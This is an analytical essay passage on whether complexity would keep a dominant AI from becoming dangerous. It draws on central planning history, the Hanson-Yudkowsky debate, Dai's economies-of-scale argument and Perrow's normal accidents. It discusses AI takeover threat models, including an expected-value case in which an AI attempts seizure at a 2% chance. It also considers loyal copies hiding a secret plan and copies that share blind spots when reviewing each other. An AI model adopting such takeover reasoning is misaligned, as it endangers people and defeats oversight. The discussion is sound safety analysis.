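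A separate simulation tested whether people would gain by exaggerating their needs. They didn't, because 91% of the exaggerations were caught and heavily punished. But the simulation gave its auditor a fairly accurate estimate of each person's true needs that nobody could corrupt. With such an auditor, Soviet and Chinese planners would have had much less trouble with false reports.

### What a fair test would need

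Fernández Salguero recommends comparing planning and markets in the same physical economy, where a bakery needs flour whether a planner or a market supplies it. Firms should be able to enter new industries, and both firms and planners should have to pay for new factories and wait for them to be built. Each participant should see only what it could realistically know, and should be able to lie about it. Essential reserves and legal protections should be separate parts that either system can use, so that researchers can tell whether planning itself made the difference.

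He also wants the simulation to use real data about at least one country. After the designers finish their planner and market, an independent team should test them in worlds the designers haven't seen. He expects the planner to win less often under these conditions.

Even this would leave out much of what the sceptics care about unless the simulated people could invent products and change their minds about what they want. It would also need a planner who could pursue bad aims, since Acemoglu's objection would apply even to a plan without errors.

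A shop chain could run a smaller test in the real world by letting an AI system at headquarters make the decisions for a random half of its shops, leaving local managers to make them for the rest, and comparing profits, waste and empty shelves. To see whether managers hide what they know, the chain could tell some of them in advance that the system would learn from their records. The chain would still buy at prices set in outside markets, so the experiment could test Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's claims about firms but not whether a whole economy could manage without markets.

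## Whether complexity would hold back a very powerful AI system

If large plans so often fail, one might hope that a very powerful AI system would fail too, before it could do much damage. As an argument, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Large centralised systems fail because of their complexity.
2. An AI that dominated the world would be a large centralised system.
3. It would fail before it could do serious harm.
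4. So a dominant AI would never become a serious danger.

A dominant AI would be one kind of singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world government with its own army would also count, even if it weren't a dictatorship.

### Four arguments that sound alike

Several well-known writers have argued that complexity limits AI, but they mean different things by it.

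The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought an AI might learn to improve its own design and use each improvement to find the next, until it could take over the world. Hanson doubted that one small project could get so far ahead of everyone else. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better tools. They invented the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of their funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

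He also thought that people who imagine the future underestimate how much people depend on each other. They picture self-sufficient colonies in space, although a self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier and hardly anybody wants to found one. An isolated AI project would improve over time, but so would its rivals, which could also trade with the rest of the world.

Hanson calculated that Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capability to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which is at least 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky replied that most of the growth would take longer, and that his argument would still hold if an AI took two years to pull ahead. Hanson did not claim that a large AI would collapse under its own complexity, and he guessed that once computers could simulate human brains, the economy's doubling time might fall to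 between a week and a month.

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it. According to the AI Impacts summary *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought human-level AI would require engineers to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch, and he did not expect it by 2045. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) replied that people can simulate a system without understanding it. Neural networks have since supported this reply, because they can write programs although nobody fully understands how they work. The complexity brake was also a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive late. It would slow an existing system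 only if the system had to understand itself to improve.

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the world is hard to predict. If so, people with AI tools for short tasks might compete quite well with an AI that has long-term goals of its own. A simple calculation supports this. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, a planner whose starting information is a thousand times more accurate can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

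But long-term goals don't always need long forecasts. A sailor can cross an ocean by correcting her course every few minutes, without predicting each gust. An AI that acted quickly and checked the results could do the same, so Barak and Edelman's argument works best against elaborate plans that nobody can revise once they are under way.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming a rival species. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their view that the word "superintelligence" confuses capability with power. A system may be very capable without anyone giving it control, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, says they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

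The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues, however, that safety won't take care of itself. It urges governments to invest heavily in resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society. It calls a policy of keeping AI out of the wrong hands brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint.

These writers give reasons why powerful AI might arrive late, grow slowly or stay under human control. But the reassuring argument depends on an already dominant AI breaking down from within, and they give little reason to expect that.

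### Workers who want the same thing

Many of the problems that limit human organisations come from people wanting different things. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that the parts of an AI need not have preferences of their own. A human company has to supervise its staff and worry that they will sell its secrets to a competitor, but an AI would have no employees who could become disgruntled or be bribed. He adds that perfectly loyal parts would also make it easier for an AI to pursue a secret plan for a long time.

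*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) applies the same idea to firms. Large firms save money by sharing fixed costs, but they eventually stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of staff. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, most coordination costs would disappear, and Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

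For example, suppose a firm can make a part for £1. One customer would pay up to £10 for it and another up to £4, but the firm doesn't know which is which and has to set a single price. At £10 it sells one part and makes £9, while at £4 it sells two and makes £6. So it charges £10, and the second customer goes without a part that is worth £3 more to him than it costs to make. If the firm and both customers were copies with one goal, the customers could truthfully say what the part was worth to them, and both would get one.

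In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that workers in large companies may also struggle to understand the plan. When he worked in such companies, he hadn't disagreed with the company's aims, but its plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Even perfectly loyal workers would need to know what to do, and explaining the whole plan to all of them might take a lot of work.

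Dai answered that an AI-run company wouldn't need to explain the whole plan. It could run each division like a separate firm, with a chief executive who steps in only in the rare cases when the divisions would gain by coordinating. Shah objected that divisions which never compete with outside firms lose a useful test of how well they perform. Dai thought that separate accounts could still reveal a division that was losing money. The exchange left Shah more convinced that conflicting interests cause most of the trouble in large organisations. But Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had told him that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly.

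Dai's scheme of divisions weakens the reassuring argument's second premise, that an AI would have to centrally plan the world in detail to dominate it. A dominant AI might instead leave most decisions to its divisions.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* ends by suggesting that some countries might put their whole economies under one AI and outcompete those that refused. Shah doubted that competitive pressure would be so strong, since a country doesn't vanish when its economy is less efficient than its neighbour's. Dai himself pointed out that many Western intellectuals once expected Soviet planning to outperform markets, partly on theoretical grounds. He called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing.

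### The five failure modes in copies of one model

An organisation made of copies of one AI model would be less prone than a human organisation to some of the familiar failure modes and more prone to others.

The size of the calculation would be less of a problem for a very powerful AI system, but extra computing power has limited effect on the hardest planning problems. If the work grows with the size of the problem to the power 3.5, as Shalizi estimates for linear programming, a computer a thousand times faster can solve a problem only about seven times as large in the same time. An AI could still do well with plans that were good enough rather than the best possible.

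A very powerful AI system could also avoid some coordination by thinking faster, because one mind doing the work of a hundred people wouldn't need to consult colleagues. Yudkowsky points out that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones. Thinking faster helps with this kind of work in a way that adding researchers can't.

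Bad incentives would be a much smaller problem if the copies really shared a goal, but the copies might not share one. Two employees who want the same promotion are rivals because they want the same thing. Copies that each wanted their own task to succeed could likewise compete for computing time. Companies also give copies different instructions, so one might be trying to cut costs while another tries to deliver on time. And if an AI trained a new model to do some of its work, it would have to make sure the new model shared its goals, which people don't yet know how to do reliably.

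A single copy may not pursue one goal consistently. A 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI and bureaucracy cites research by Hägele and colleagues suggesting that language models become less coherent as they reason for longer, and that making them larger doesn't readily fix this. Inconsistent copies might coordinate badly, but they would also be harder to predict.

Missing local knowledge would be a smaller obstacle for a very powerful AI system than it was for Soviet planners. A ministry that lets a factory manager make his own decisions risks being cheated. An AI could leave a decision to a copy of itself at the factory without that risk, provided the copy shared its aims, and the copy could use local knowledge without sending it to the centre. But people would still hold much of that knowledge, and they could refuse to share it or lie. Anything the copies did send to the centre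 would be a summary that left out some of what they knew.

Decentralisation also produces new ideas, because people who disagree try different things. A single AI could imitate this to some extent by giving its copies different ideas to pursue. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which reached a very high level at the computer game StarCraft II in 2019, by having a league of different versions play against each other. One system could even waste less effort than a market, where ten firms may each try the same unsuccessful idea because none of them publishes its results.

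In StarCraft, however, the rules determine who has won. Elsewhere, an AI would have to judge which ideas deserved more time, and copies with the same judgement would all give up on the same good idea. To avoid this, it would have to keep supporting projects it firmly believed were mistakes. We don't know whether a single system could do that well. But an AI could be worse than a market at inventing things and still be powerful enough to dominate that market.

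Coupling would remain a serious problem because an AI would need electricity and chips, and a fault at one supplier could stop thousands of data centres from expanding. Yudkowsky thought future production might become more self-contained, since an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own chips instead of sending it to distant specialists. Hanson replied that this arrangement suits present conditions and may be a poor guide to future ones.

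Using many copies of one model adds another kind of coupling, because the copies all have the same faults. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The computers belonged to mostly unrelated organisations, but they ran the same software. Similarly, an input that confuses one copy of a model is likely to confuse the rest.

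Identical copies of an AI would have less reason than a Chinese official in 1958 to hide bad news, but they can't report a problem that none of them notices. Suppose a reviewer misses one fault in ten. Three independent reviewers will all miss the same fault only one time in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies, and half of the faults each one misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one fault in twenty, fifty times as many. Adding more copies would hardly help. Physical experiments or a different model might reveal the fault, but if one AI were dominant, there might be nobody left outside it who could point out a mistake.

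These changes don't clearly make complexity more or less of an obstacle. An organisation of AI copies could grow larger than a human one before internal coordination became too difficult, but it would be more likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. If so, it would fail less often than a human organisation, but its failures would do more damage.

### Why failure would not mean safety

Even if a dominant AI would eventually fail, that is reassuring only if the failure comes early and is fairly harmless. The Great Leap Forward missed its goals and still caused a famine that killed millions. The Soviet economy performed badly for decades, but the state built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in that time.

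Harmful aims can also require much less knowledge than useful ones. Mises and Hayek argued that planners can't find out how to give millions of people what they want, but an AI that wasn't trying to do this would avoid most of that problem. If it aimed only to secure electricity and computers for itself, its task would resemble the Manhattan Project's more than Gosplan's, because the Manhattan Project had one goal and an easy test of success.

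An AI might also try to take over even if it expected to fail. Yudkowsky gave an example in which an AI with the only advanced nanotechnology gains 10 units of value by trading with people and 1,000 by seizing everything. He assumed the seizure would succeed. But if a failed attempt is possible and worth nothing to the AI, and the AI picks the option with the higher expected value, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. At a 2% chance, the attempt is worth 20 units, twice the value of trading, although 49 out of 50 attempts would fail, and people could still get hurt in the failed ones. The numbers are invented, and an AI that people could punish or switch off after a failure would have more reason to be careful.

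The danger might also come from many AI systems instead of one. Competing systems owned by different companies are not a central plan, so we can learn little from the history of central planning about whether they would fail. Yudkowsky thought that AIs with no concern for people might reach a compromise with each other and leave humans out of it. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that they would have trouble exterminating people without damaging those institutions. His reply depends on AIs and people still relying on the same institutions. People would lose that protection if AIs could build separate ones that worked as well.

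Competing systems can also do unintended damage. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, all within about an hour. They fell partly because trading programs reacted to each other's sales, with no central authority directing them.

### Normal accidents

*Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, explains how complexity can make a system more dangerous. Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, which began when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out, and the operators thought the valve had closed, but this meant only that the control system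 had sent the signal to close it.

Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators concluded from other instruments that the reactor contained too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped. None of the first few faults was extraordinary, and several were in equipment meant to make the reactor safer.

Perrow thought such accidents are likely in tightly coupled systems with complex interactions, meaning that the parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't expect and the operators can't easily see. Small faults in such a system will eventually combine. He called the result a "normal" accident because it comes from how the system is built, even if it is rare.

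| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most assembly-line factories | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power stations |

A university can be very complicated without being especially dangerous, because there is usually time to sort out a muddle in one department. A nuclear power station doesn't allow that time. Its operators also need the freedom to investigate when something unexpected happens, but in a tightly coupled system everyone has to respond quickly and in a coordinated way, which favours strict central control. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully satisfy both needs.

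Perrow's critics point to organisations that run risky technology with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that the staff trained constantly, reported their own mistakes and had several people check important tasks. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing if he saw something wrong. The hierarchy was strict in ordinary conditions, but in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This arrangement partly answers his dilemma.

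The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off a sabotage alarm at other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing and stopped them before take-off. Sagan had expected the more optimistic theory to do well, since these weapons had never detonated by accident, but he concluded that Perrow's explained the record better.

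Another critic, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling precisely enough to measure them. He also thought the theory covered few real accidents, and that bad management could explain even Three Mile Island. A valve similar to the one that stuck open there had also stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and nobody had properly warned the Three Mile Island operators. Perrow himself accepted that many famous disasters, including Chernobyl, had more ordinary causes.

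These criticisms make it doubtful that complex systems are bound to have terrible accidents, but they don't help the reassuring argument, because complexity doesn't make a system weak whether Perrow or his critics are right. If Perrow is right, a large AI system that controls power grids or weapons could become more dangerous as it becomes more complex. The reactor at Three Mile Island stopped generating electricity on the morning of its accident, just as it became most dangerous. If his critics are right, careful organisations can keep a complex system running for decades, and a dominant AI might do so too.

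AI could also tighten the coupling. If copies of a model respond to each other in milliseconds, a person has no time to intervene, for example by driving onto the runway. Pauses between steps and limits on what each copy can do would help, but they would slow the system down, so companies in a race would be tempted to remove them.

### What the argument gets right

The history of central planning is a better reason to doubt that an AI-run society would work well. Bullock, Hammond and Krier, whose 2025 paper the Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises, describe how a "single, vast, AGI system" might do all the work of a government bureaucracy. They accept that this could threaten people's freedom. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has written that managers will be able to give orders to millions of AI agents and have them obey without question.

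The essay's central objection is that officials spend much of their time choosing between aims with no common measure. In the 1930s, the American government's Work Projects Administration was supposed both to help unemployed people immediately and to stimulate the economy. Suppose one scheme employs 1,000 people now and does little for industry, while another employs 400 and does a lot. An AI can estimate both results, but even with more computing power it can't determine which is better until somebody decides how many jobs the extra growth is worth. That decision is political because people disagree about it.

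Unusual cases are another difficulty. An official who meets a family that doesn't fit the rules may realise that the rules are wrong. A statistical model learns mostly from common cases, so it handles those well, but it may apply the usual pattern to an unusual family with high confidence. For similar reasons, a model that summarises thousands of public comments on a new law will probably find the main complaints but may miss a new problem that only one person has noticed.

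False reporting would continue as long as people worked in the system. Chinese leaders have promoted provincial officials partly for achieving economic growth, which has encouraged those officials to manipulate growth statistics. If the leaders relied on an AI's summaries instead, officials could fill their files with documents that made the summaries more favourable.

The essay is mostly about language models and their likely successors, so some of its objections may weaken as AI improves. It also acknowledges that AI could be good at some things that bureaucracies do badly. Branches of the American armed forces use different terms for the same things, and a language model could translate between them, though that wouldn't settle which branch should get the money. It could also combine records from offices that have never compared their files.

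Hanson's point about dependence is somewhat reassuring for a different reason. If an AI needed human suppliers for many years, the suppliers would have time to notice that something was wrong and could refuse to help. This would work only if they recognised the danger and were willing to lose the business.

People can also do damage by relying on a future AI before it exists. A contributor to the essay asked somebody close to DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to federal agencies, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.
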